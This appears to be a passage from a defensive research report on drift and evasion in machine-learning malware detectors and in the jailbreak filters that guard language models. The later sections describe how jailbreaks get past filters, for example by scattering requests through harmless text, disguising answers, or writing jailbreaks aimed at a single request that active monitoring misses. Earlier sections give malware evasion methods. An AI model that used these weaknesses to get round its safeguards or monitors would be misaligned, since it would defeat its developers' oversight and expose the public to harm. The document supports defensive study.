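If one classifier covers all malware, a change in one family can weaken the detection of another. Suppose a naive Bayes model learns from 900 samples of family A and 100 of family B. All 1,000 samples start automatically when the phone is switched on, which only 10 per cent of benign apps do, so that feature's weight is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. If family A's developers drop the feature, only 10 per cent of the malware in the next training set has it, and the weight falls to ln(0.1/0.1) = 0. The feature then no longer helps the classifier detect family B,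 even though B hasn't changed.

Kantchelian and colleagues proposed isolation, which means training a separate classifier for each family and combining the results. Baqazi lists two ways to train these classifiers. In the one-vs-good method, the classifier for B is trained to separate B from benign software only, so the weight stays at 2.3 whatever the attackers behind A do. In the one-vs-all method, it is trained to separate B from everything else, including A. With 9,000 benign apps in the training data, the weight would be about 2.4 if A lacked the feature and 1.7 if A had it. The attackers behind A could therefore weaken the classifier for B by copying B's features, so one-vs-good isolates the families better.

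False alarms add up across the classifiers. Fifty classifiers that each flag 0.1 per cent of benign files could together flag up to 5 per cent. To guarantee a total of no more than 1 per cent, the defender would have to limit each one to 0.02 per cent, and each would then miss more malware. Analysts must also assign samples to families, and small families provide few examples to learn from.

Isolation offers no direct protection against a new family, such as Dnotua in the Android data described earlier. Families overlap, so an existing classifier may catch a new one by luck, as the model trained on Dowgin did with most later Kuguo apps. Neither experiment Baqazi describes tests isolation, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning like the example above.

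### Correcting confirmed errors at once

Kantchelian and colleagues also wanted classifiers to be responsive, meaning that once someone confirms a serious error, the classifier should stop making it. Ordinary retraining doesn't guarantee this, because a learning algorithm minimises the total penalty over all its training examples and may keep mislabelling one if correcting it would increase the penalty on others. A phishing filter retrained on a million pages may still let through a page that fooled 5,000 people, even if analysts added that page to the training set.

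Baqazi gives two reasons why designers had overlooked responsiveness. A model that makes no errors on its training data often generalises poorly, because it has memorised accidental details of the examples. It has also learned any incorrect labels in the data.

Kantchelian and colleagues responded by requiring zero error only on high-impact instances and by adding a blocklist and an allowlist, which overrule the classifier for the inputs they contain. The learning algorithm can then keep fitting the general pattern, and analysts need to be certain of only a few labels. This seems to answer both objections well, although a wrong entry on a list will do harm until somebody removes it.

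A blocklist of exact files can't stop variants, because a malware author who changes a packer's encryption key gets a new file that isn't on the list. But it does stop attackers from reusing one successful file, so they have to make every copy different. If a more general rule can match what the copies have in common, attackers have to vary that too, which the head of AI at Sophos pointed out is the expensive part.

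A defender whose model is a group of decision trees can also repeatedly construct attacks on it and add trees to correct the errors. *Taming Evasions in Machine Learning Based Detection Pipelines* introduces this method, called adversarial boosting. On a standard test, recognising handwritten digits, it made the group five times less susceptible to evasion than an ordinary one.

### Scores that additions can't lower

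Many of the attacks described so far add benign content, such as good words in spam or code from harmless apps in malware. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, proposed a classifier that such additions can't fool. It is monotone, which means that

if x_i ≤ x′_i for every feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

where f is the malice score. An attacker who can only increase features can never lower the score, even with full knowledge of the model.

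The guarantee is useful only if the features are easy to increase and hard to decrease. Ransomware has to read and write files. Its author can easily add pointless file operations, but can't remove the necessary ones without breaking the program. Incer and colleagues kept eight of the thirteen feature categories from an earlier detector. They dropped network addresses, for example, because an attacker can easily move to another server.

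Incer and colleagues changed other features to fit the rule. The earlier detector had a separate feature for each packer, and an attacker could turn one off by switching to another packer. They replaced these with a single feature that shows whether a program uses any packer. They turned counts into yes-or-no features, such as whether a program opens at least 32 files. They also reversed the digital signature feature, so that it is 1 if no trusted company has signed the program. An attacker can easily strip a signature from a file, but can't easily get a trusted company to sign malware.

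*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) shows that, with suitable processing of the features, every robust classifier can be interpreted as a monotone one. A classifier is robust to a set of changes if none of them turns a malicious verdict into a benign one. If we rank each input below the inputs it can be changed into, a robust classifier is monotone because its verdict never goes from malicious to benign as we move up the ranking.

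The same paper describes another way to make a classifier robust, by using only features that attackers can hardly modify. The classifier can then be of any kind. Few features are that hard to modify, but some come close. *Taming Evasions in Machine Learning Based Detection Pipelines* measures how repetitive social media comments are by how well they compress. Deliberate misspellings barely affect this measure. Used alone, it identified spam with a precision 15 percentage points higher than a leading detection system's.

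### Why a maximum works where a sum fails

MalSets, the monotone detector that Herzog and colleagues proposed in 2026, takes the maximum over an app's features, whereas most detectors take a sum. Suppose a detector that sums gives +2 to sending paid text messages, +1 to hiding the app's icon, and −4 to containing a calendar, and flags any app with a total above 0. A malicious app with the first two features scores 3 and is flagged. If its author adds a calendar, the total falls to −1 and the app gets through. Adding a feature can't lower a maximum, so this kind of evasion doesn't work against MalSets.

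| | Before | After adding the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 + 1 = 3, flagged | 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, passed |
| Maximum | 2, flagged | 2, flagged |

The calendar cancels the other evidence in the sum, but it can't lower the maximum.

One number per feature is too crude for a real detector, so MalSets gives each feature 200 numbers, called channels, and takes the maximum in each channel separately. It then multiplies each maximum by a weight and adds up the results. The weights must not be negative, because otherwise adding a feature could lower the score. Suppose a second channel measures resemblance to office software, with values of 0 for the text messages and the hidden icon, and 3 for the calendar. Adding the calendar raises this channel's maximum from 0 to 3. If the first channel has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, the score falls from 2 to −1 and the malware gets through.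 With a weight of 0.5 on the second channel, the score rises from 2 to 3.5.

The general argument has the same two steps. Let S be the app's features, φ_j(s) the value of feature s in channel j, and o the features that the attacker adds. Then

r_j(S) = the largest φ_j(s) over all s in S

r_j(S ∪ o) = max(r_j(S), r_j(o)) ≥ r_j(S)

so no channel can fall. The score is

f(S) = b + the sum over channels of w_j × r_j(S), with every w_j ≥ 0

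where b is a constant. If no r_j falls and no w_j is negative, f can't fall either. The argument also requires the model to compute each feature's values separately, so that a new feature can't change the values of the old ones.

Herzog and colleagues tested versions that lacked part of this design. The version with the maximum but unrestricted weights is the open-vocabulary set model from the 30-month experiment, and disguises nearly always worked against it when it couldn't learn from them. An ordinary neural network with non-negative weights only in its last layer failed every time, because its first layer still added up positive and negative values. A sum also works if no feature can contribute a negative value, but many small contributions can then add up in benign apps as well as malicious ones. This version had a slightly lower F1 than MalSets, 0.363 compared with 0.384.

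### What monotonicity costs

A genuine calendar app might send paid text messages as reminders. In the example, the sum gives it a score of 2 − 4 = −2 and correctly lets it through, while the maximum gives it a score of 2 and flags it. In a monotone classifier, no feature can lower an app's score, so the classifier either raises false alarms about such apps or misses the malware that resembles them.

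Incer and colleagues compared the monotone classifier with an ordinary one on 1.1 million Windows programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. At each of five dates, they trained both on 500,000 earlier scans and tested them on the next 40,000. The ordinary classifier detected 74.6 per cent of malware on average and the monotone one 61.9 per cent, both with a false positive rate of about 1 per cent. They call this difference of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". Part of it comes from features that they dropped from the monotone classifier but kept in the ordinary one.

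Herzog and colleagues isolated the effect of the restriction by giving both versions of each Android detector access to the same features.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.305 | 0.236 | 23% |
| Decision trees | 0.381 | 0.239 | 37% |
| Neural network | 0.375 | 0.131 | 65% |
| Set model with open vocabulary (MalSets) | 0.481 | 0.384 | 20% |

MalSets loses the least, partly because it can use every feature in an app. The other detectors in the table use a fixed list of 10,000 features. For 32 per cent of the malware, some benign app has all the same features from that list and others besides, so a monotone detector can't flag the malware without flagging the benign app too. That share falls to 3 per cent when the detector can use every feature.

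Defenders can avoid most of the loss in detection by running a monotone and an ordinary classifier together and flagging a file if either does. In one of Incer and colleagues' tests, the monotone classifier detected 56 per cent of malware, the ordinary one detected 69 per cent, and the pair detected 73 per cent with about 1 per cent false positives. When the ordinary classifier was used alone and allowed a similar false positive rate, it detected 74 per cent. If attackers then learned to evade the ordinary classifier completely by adding features, the pair would still detect 56 per cent.

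Microsoft uses a similar arrangement in its Defender antivirus product. It deployed its first monotone models in late 2018, alongside its ordinary ones, and combines their outputs. On their own, the monotone models detect less malware, but one of them protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model stops. This evidence is valuable because it comes from a deployed system, but it doesn't show how attackers responded.

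*Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) starts with a fully monotone neural network and relaxes some of its constraints to improve accuracy. But once a weight can be negative, the general guarantee no longer holds, and the defender has to rely on tests against particular attacks.

### What a monotone classifier still misses

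The guarantee fails if an attacker can make a change that the designer considered too difficult. Incer and colleagues assumed that malware authors couldn't get a trusted signature. But according to Microsoft, attackers have impersonated registered businesses to obtain trusted certificates, and LockerGoga, a strain of ransomware used against industrial companies in 2019, carried a valid signature. Incer and colleagues' rule for trusting signatures would have caught some of these cases, because it accepted only well-known signers with at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data. It wouldn't help against a certificate stolen from one of those signers. Microsoft's monotone models ignore certificates.

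Attackers can also remove or replace suspicious features. Herzog and colleagues leave this out of their tests, although they cite research showing it is feasible. A malware author might, for example, replace a well-known library with a rare one that does the same job. Incer and colleagues argue that retraining makes such changes harder over time, because attackers first remove whatever their malware doesn't need, and the next model then learns from features they can't easily give up. This is plausible if there are only a few ways to do the same job, but less so if attackers can keep finding new ones.

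Monotone classifiers also decay. Incer and colleagues trained one on scans from before 22 March 2013. It detected 57 per cent of malware just after that date but only 44 per cent in June 2014, while its false positive rate rose from 1.0 to 4.6 per cent. The ordinary classifier's detection rate fell from 68 to 47 per cent. Both therefore need retraining, and the guarantee covers only one model at a time, so malware that this month's model detects may get past next month's without being modified.

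Retraining gives attackers a chance to poison the training data, a problem both papers leave unsolved. Monotonicity prevents a weight from becoming negative, but not from shrinking to zero. If an attacker publishes hundreds of harmless apps that send paid text messages, and analysts correctly label them benign, the next model may give that feature no weight, which would let through malware that relies on it.

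### Hiding part of the classifier

All the monotone designs assume that attackers may know the whole model. Another approach is to limit what attackers can learn. Sethi and colleagues argue that without such limits, a strict classifier can be a poor choice, because anyone who gets past it has learned exactly what benign inputs look like.

They illustrate this with a simple case, shown here for ten yes-or-no features. The only legitimate training example has all ten, the only malicious one has none, and the attacker tries random combinations.

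| Rule for accepting an input | Chance that a random input gets through | Chance that an accepted input matches the legitimate example exactly |
|---|---|---|
| It has one particular feature | 1 in 2 | 1 in 512 |
| It has all ten features | 1 in 1,024 | Certain |
| It has at least one feature | 1,023 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,023 |
| It has all of five features picked at random | 1 in 32 | 1 in 32 |

An exact match is the data nullification described earlier, which retraining on the same features can't undo. The strictest rule is the hardest to evade, but also the hardest to recover from once evaded. Real attackers don't guess at random and legitimate inputs vary, so the exact odds in the table mean little, but it does show that making evasion harder can conflict with making recovery easier.

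Sethi and Kantardzic try to make recovery easier with a hidden second model. Their system ranks the features by how well each separates the two classes, then assigns them alternately to two models. The visible model classifies the inputs. The hidden model receives the same inputs, but its output never affects the response users get. Attackers can therefore learn by probing which of the visible model's features to imitate, but not which of the hidden model's features matter. If the two models start to disagree unusually often, the system requests human labels. It retrains only if the labels confirm that performance has dropped.

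Suppose the models normally disagree on 2,000 of 100,000 inputs a day. Attackers then get 600 attacks a day past the visible model, and the hidden model flags 500 of them. The number of disagreements rises to about 2,500, far outside the normal variation of about 45 if inputs are independent. An analyst who reviewed 80 of these disagreements a day would find about 16 missed attacks, compared with about one every two days from reviewing 80 random inputs a day that the visible model had passed. But if the attackers sent a tenth as many attacks, there would be only about 50 extra disagreements, which could easily be chance.

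Sethi and Kantardzic added simulated adversarial drift to cybersecurity data and tested the system on it. The system detected the drift reliably and recovered quickly, using labels for less than 6 per cent of the data on average. Conventional drift detectors that also had only some of the labels failed to detect the drift. Because the attacks were simulated, the results don't show how the system would cope with criminals who suspected there was a hidden model.

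The visible model uses only half of the features, so attackers can get past it more easily. Sethi and Kantardzic accept this in return for better detection and recovery afterwards. The design also requires two sets of features that can each classify inputs alone and don't change together. Their example is a login system that checks both a face and a fingerprint. If the two sets are closely related, an attacker who imitates one will partly imitate the other.

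The standard objection to such designs is Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should remain secure even if the adversary knows how it works. Sethi and Kantardzic reply that they hide only the importance of some features, not the features themselves or the design, but that information can leak too. Their procedure always divides the same ranking in the same way, so an attacker with similar training data could probably reproduce much of the split. The defender could prevent this by tossing a coin for each neighbouring pair of features, and could toss again after a leak. An attacker with similar data could still work out which features matter and imitate all of them at once. In the Windows and Android experiments described earlier, attackers who had a tenth of the training files often got past both a classifier and a separate drift detector.

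### Random, limited and delayed answers

Random answers can also make probing less informative. Sethi and colleagues mention one method, giving the correct answer only 80 per cent of the time. An attacker can overcome this by submitting the same input 11 times and taking the majority answer, which will be correct about 99 per cent of the time. The defender could prevent this by always giving the same answer to the same input, but the attacker could then change an irrelevant word each time. A filter that treated all its traffic this way would also get a fifth of ordinary inputs wrong.

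Choosing at random among several good classifiers loses less accuracy. Sethi and colleagues describe research in which a spam filter switched among 100 ways of weighting its component models, which made it harder to evade in simulations. They also report a proof that choosing among the classifiers with equal probability is the best strategy against targeted attacks, while using no randomness is best against indiscriminate ones. Random selection may do little to discourage mass attacks, because a spammer who sends a million messages can be satisfied if half of them arrive.

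A defender can also withhold answers from people who seem to be probing, or give them false ones. Microsoft explains that running models only on its own servers helps with this, because malware authors can't test new versions against those models offline. They must either skip the test or let Microsoft observe it. If Microsoft observes a test, it has a chance to respond before the attack begins, though attackers can still practise on a surrogate model.

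Delaying the answers gives the defender more time to retrain. In the earlier timing example, tripling the time attackers need to find a new blind spot would help as much as retraining three times as often. But many defences can't delay their answers. A malware detector has to block a program before it runs, and a spammer with an account behind the filter can see which messages arrive. A delay also helps little against an attack that needs only a few answers, such as the one in *REPLICANT*.

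### Hardening a detector that adapts to drift

A defender whose detector already copes well with ordinary drift may want to harden it against attack without starting again. Li and colleagues tried this in 2026 with AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that adapts each month using a large set of older labelled files and a small set of newer ones.

AdvDA has three parts. One neural network turns each file into an internal representation, another uses the representation to classify the file, and a third tries to tell from it whether the file is old or new. Training adjusts the first two to keep

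error on old files + λ_1 × error on new files + λ_2 × difference between old and new

as small as possible, where λ_1 and λ_2 set the importance of each part. The difference is large when the third network can easily tell old files from new ones. If it can't, the representation contains little information about a file's age, and what the classifier learned from old files is more likely to apply to new ones.

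Li and colleagues used two attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) and MalGuise. PGD needs full access to the classifier. It changes a file's list of feature values in small steps, each chosen to increase the classifier's error, and doesn't produce a working program. MalGuise needs only the classifier's score and alters the program itself, which still works as before. It reroutes some of the program's function calls through a new section filled with instructions that do nothing, and searches for the combination of changes that lowers the score most.

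To harden the detector, they replaced some of its training files with versions altered by one of the attacks and continued training. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against detectors hardened with the same attack.

| Altered files used in training | PGD | MalGuise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13% |
| New files only | 28.6% | 5.1% |
| Old and new files | 3.2% | 3.2% |

Robustness learned from old files only partly carried over to new ones. Adding altered old files to the training data made a large difference against PGD, but it reduced MalGuise's success rate by less than two percentage points, while malware detection fell by 32 to 44 per cent and training took about 77 times as long. Li and colleagues therefore recommend altering only the new files when defending against MalGuise, an approach that left ordinary detection about as good as before.

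All the hardened versions trained on at least some altered new files, so the experiment doesn't show whether a detector hardened only on last year's files would resist attacks that use this year's malware. A cautious defender would generate a fresh set of altered files at every monthly update.

Training detectors on PGD's changes made them no better at resisting MalGuise, and detectors trained on MalGuise's changes remained fully vulnerable to PGD. Criminals need programs that run, so the defence against MalGuise is probably more useful, but it may not work against the next method of altering programs. A monotone classifier resists even untried additions, as long as they only increase its feature values. MalGuise also adds code, but this protection would not apply to a detector whose feature values can fall when code is added.

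## Do the filters that guard language models drift in the same way?

AI companies train their language models to refuse harmful requests, but some users look for prompts, called jailbreaks, that make a model answer anyway. Many companies therefore add a filter, a separate classifier that screens the prompts, the answers or both. The filter faces much the same problem as a malware detector, because users choose the prompts and copy the ones that work. This can move traffic into a blind spot even if nobody studies the filter. The company can retrain the filter far more often than the language model. As Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime*, a model's safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

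### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues couldn't test on a company's real traffic for privacy reasons, so they built a substitute dataset covering February to December 2023. It contains 19,650 benign prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and about 3,900 jailbreaks. The jailbreaks are general-purpose, meaning a user can attach any harmful request to them. The researchers attached a different request to nearly every one so that a detector couldn't rely on memorising the requests.

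About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. Archived copies of the site show how the votes for 76 of them changed over time. The researchers drew ten jailbreaks for each day, imitating two kinds of user. Novices pick jailbreaks in proportion to their votes, while experienced users pick them in proportion to how fast their votes are rising. Suppose jailbreak A has 300 votes and gains 1 a day, while B has 100 votes and gains 9. Novices choose B 25 per cent of the time and experienced users choose it 90 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of both, B makes up 57.5 per cent of that day's jailbreaks on average.

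The researchers trained the detector, a small language model, on labelled prompts from the first month. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later. For a service that received 1,000 jailbreaks a day, misses would have risen from 2 a day to 55.

The prompt detector decayed much more slowly than the Android detectors described earlier, but it had an easier task. Its 3,000 jailbreaks from the website are copies of at most 76 texts, so it mostly had to recognise a familiar text with a new request attached.

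### When self-training works

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on its own labels, with no human labels after the first month. At the same false positive rate, it missed 0.3 per cent of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with about 4 per cent without retraining. Retraining on correct labels for every prompt did no better.

Self-training badly degraded the Android detector DroidEvolver, and further tests show that the method could easily have failed here too. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed at a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent.

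| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining | Never retrained | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | Weekly | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| One week | Every two months | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

A detector that starts with only a week of human labels mislabels more prompts, and then trains on those wrong labels. If a month or more also passes between retrainings, the jailbreaks have changed so much by the time the detector labels them that self-training barely improves it.

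Retraining on only the most uncertain half of each week's prompts also failed. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the resulting detector missed 2.2 per cent of jailbreaks, compared with 2.0 per cent for one that was never retrained. Uncertain inputs are often the best ones to send to a human, but they are also the ones the model is most likely to mislabel.

About one prompt in six in this collection is a jailbreak, which is probably far more than in ordinary traffic. If a service received a million prompts, of which 100 were jailbreaks, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 1,000 false alarms. A detector that trained on its own labels would then have ten harmless prompts marked as jailbreaks for every real one. In the study's collection, the same rate produces only about 20 false alarms, compared with nearly 3,900 real jailbreaks. Self-training may therefore not work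 as well in a real service unless humans check the alarms.

### Testing what a prompt does

Self-training helps little against a jailbreak unlike anything in the training data. The study's second method, active monitoring, tests how a suspicious prompt affects a model instead of analyzing the prompt's wording.

The system starts with prompts whose answers an automatic moderation tool has flagged as harmful. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak in each prompt from the harmful request attached to it. The system then attaches ten other requests to the jailbreak, each for a different kind of harm, and gives the resulting prompts to a small language model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the original prompt a jailbreak. Some long prompts produce the same harmful story whatever request is attached, so their ten answers contain only one kind of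 harm. Counting kinds of harm prevents the common mistake of labeling these prompts jailbreaks.

At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, active monitoring caught 95.9 per cent of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. The self-trained detector did better on familiar jailbreaks, but active monitoring's performance did not decline over the ten months. Two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak were absent from the data. Among those that produced harmful answers, active monitoring caught 79 per cent of one kind and 51 per cent of the other, while the self-trained detector caught 14 and 10 per cent.

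Active monitoring works only after the model has answered, so it can't stop the first use of a jailbreak. It is more useful for finding new examples that analysts can confirm and add to the filter's training data.

### Attackers who don't know about the filter

Piet and colleagues assume an attacker who is unaware of the detector or doesn't try to evade it. The people who wrote jailbreaks in 2023 were trying to get past the chatbots' own safety training, and they voted for the ones that worked. The drift was therefore adversarial with respect to the chatbots but, as in the studies of archived malware, spillover for the detector, which came later.

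The main limitation of the self-training result is that it depended on jailbreaks changing slowly enough for last week's detector to label this week's prompts correctly. Nobody had a reason to make a sudden change that would defeat self-training. The self-trained detector missed about nine in ten of the computer-generated jailbreaks, which suggests what such a change could do. If users had started sending them, the detector would have added most of them to its training data as benign.

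Attackers should find active monitoring harder to evade, because a general-purpose jailbreak has to work on many requests and the monitor tests whether it does. But an attacker could write a jailbreak for one particular request, which the monitor misses by design. Such jailbreaks take more effort because the attacker can't reuse them for other requests, but that may not deter someone who needs only one answer.

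### Learning from one example

A company can start from a few confirmed jailbreaks and generate more, instead of trusting the filter's own labels. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this on six attack strategies against three language models of the time. For each strategy, they gave a language model a successful example and asked it to write up to 1,000 variants in the same style for other harmful requests. They then trained a filter on the variants and harmless prompts. Like the disguised spam that Li and Vorobeychik generated, the variants need no human labelling.

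After training on one example of each strategy, the best filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. Peng and colleagues also tested the filter on altered versions of each strategy that it had not trained on, for instance with the text in a different code. It cut the success rate of these altered attacks by a factor of more than 15, with almost no increase in refusals of harmless prompts. Simple text-matching rules also did well against the original strategies but much worse against the altered ones.

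Most of the benefit came from the number of variants. Across original and altered strategies, about 12 per cent of attacks succeeded when the filter trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, compared with about 1.3 per cent when it trained on 1,000 variants per strategy.

The altered strategies test whether a filter can generalise, but they don't show how it would fare against attackers who adapt to it, because the researchers designed them without searching for the retrained filter's weaknesses. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the method works might find ways to exploit it. They also assume that the company can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards and can tolerate a few early failures. Barth and colleagues needed the same two conditions for their reactive defender.

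### How a developer updates its filters

The most detailed public account of deployed filters comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, describes its approach. Developers write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with, and a language model generates training examples from it. To cover a new threat, developers can change the rules and generate new data without waiting for attacks.

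According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It also added 23.7 per cent to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to refusals of harmless prompts. These figures are for a later version than the prototype that people spent thousands of hours attacking. That prototype refused too many harmless requests. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the evidence for the later, more practical version came from synthetic attacks.

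Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company repairs a filter after somebody reports a jailbreak. The company generates variants of the jailbreak, as Peng and colleagues did, and trains a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes. Evaluation takes another hour or two, and deployment sometimes takes days. The company could often fix a weakness in 1 to 10 days, but expected that a fundamental one might take weeks or months.

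To test this procedure, Anthropic divided about 16,000 prompts from earlier attack exercises into two halves by date. Training on variants of the first half cut the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11 to 0.53 per cent. But false positives on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. The people who wrote the later attacks had never faced the retrained filter, so they could not adapt to it.

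The report also forecasts that effective, publicly known jailbreaks that work across a whole subject will be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. If each takes five days to fix, new ones must appear no more than once every 25 to 50 days for the forecast to hold. The forecast depends as much on how fast people find jailbreaks as on how fast the company retrains.

### When retraining isn't enough

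Later testing exposed two weaknesses in the original design, which used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scatter a harmful request through harmless text, and attacks that make the model disguise its answer. Some disguised answers are meaningless without the prompt, so a classifier that reads only the answer can't reliably tell them from innocent text, however often the developer retrains it. It needs more information, as it would to separate a harmful app from a harmless one with identical features. The new "exchange" classifier therefore reads each answer together with its prompt.

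Reading both costs more, so later versions use a cheap first stage to screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In the latest version, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the values inside the language model as it writes. This costs almost nothing because the model has already computed those values. The probe passes on about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the system then combines two scores:

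final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × second classifier's score

Suppose the system blocks anything above 0, and a jailbreak gets −1 from the second classifier but 2 from the probe. The final score is 0.65, so the system blocks it. The combination helps because the two make fairly different mistakes. But the probe works with only one language model, so a company that releases a new model also has to train a new probe.

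Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four successive systems. The table shows how many serious jailbreaks the attackers found. A jailbreak counted as serious if it drew out answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight dangerous questions. Computation is measured relative to the oldest system, a version of the original design adjusted to refuse less.

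| System | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The cost has clearly fallen, but the evidence that the latest system is harder to break is weaker than it looks. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and there would be about a one in nine chance of seeing one or none. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts. Nobody in the programme found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against either two-stage system. Expert testers outside the programme did find some against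 the version without a probe, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Anthropic has also used much broader filters. When it launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model, accepting many false positives. A filter this broad gives attackers fewer ways to evade it, but it also diverts legitimate biologists' queries. In cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing, Anthropic instead trains its classifiers to distinguish four categories of use, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign.

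### How prompts differ from malware

Attempting a jailbreak usually takes much less work than attempting to write evasive malware, because the attacker needs only text, not a working program. Still, in the exercises above, people made about 53,000 attempts for each serious jailbreak against the oldest system. Software can do much of this work. Anthropic reports that government testers built a system that automatically improved a weak jailbreak until it worked across a whole subject. But every attempt on a hosted model goes through the company's servers, where the company can detect it, while a malware author can practise offline against a surrogate.

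Jailbreaks also spread more easily than malware. Anyone who finds one online can paste it into a chatbot with a new request, whereas criminals need a way to get malware onto other people's machines. But defenders can find public jailbreaks too. Anthropic hires firms to watch public forums and black markets, and offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of general-purpose jailbreaks. A jailbreak that thousands of people use is therefore likely to stop working soon, while one that a few people keep secret may last. The secret one may matter more for the most dangerous requests, even though it hardly changes the filter's average miss rate.

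Attackers get quick feedback from a chatbot because they can usually see whether it has answered. Fable 5 even tells users when a request has gone to the weaker model, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. It is harder for attackers to judge whether the answer is any good. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult science test disguised in two ways, its accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent with one disguise and 49 per cent with the other. A malware author can run a disguised program to check that it still works, but a novice who asks how to make a weapon may not notice a wrong answer. Testers in one public challenge had an automatic grader, which real attackers lack, and still needed at least 40 rounds of grading to get through the sixth of eight questions.

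Real attackers do respond to the filters. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that sophisticated attackers continuously test the company's safeguards. This is direct evidence of a response that the 2023 data could not contain, but it doesn't show how much of the drift these attackers cause.

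Labels are in some ways easier to get for prompts than for malware, because the model's answer is immediate evidence of what a prompt does, while a malicious program may do nothing suspicious during a short test. But the correct label can depend on who is asking and on the company's current rules. Piet and colleagues assume that a prompt's label never changes, yet a company that rewrites its constitution changes the true labelling c as well as the filter. A rise in the measured miss rate may therefore reflect a stricter policy rather than a new attack.

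*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap way to label far more conversations than people could read. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to assess whether the conversation was harmful. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, Fable 5 flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. Since June 2026, Anthropic has used the method to uncover large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and to improve its other classifiers. But the two percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so a jailbreak that evades both it and Fable 5 doesn't count as a miss.
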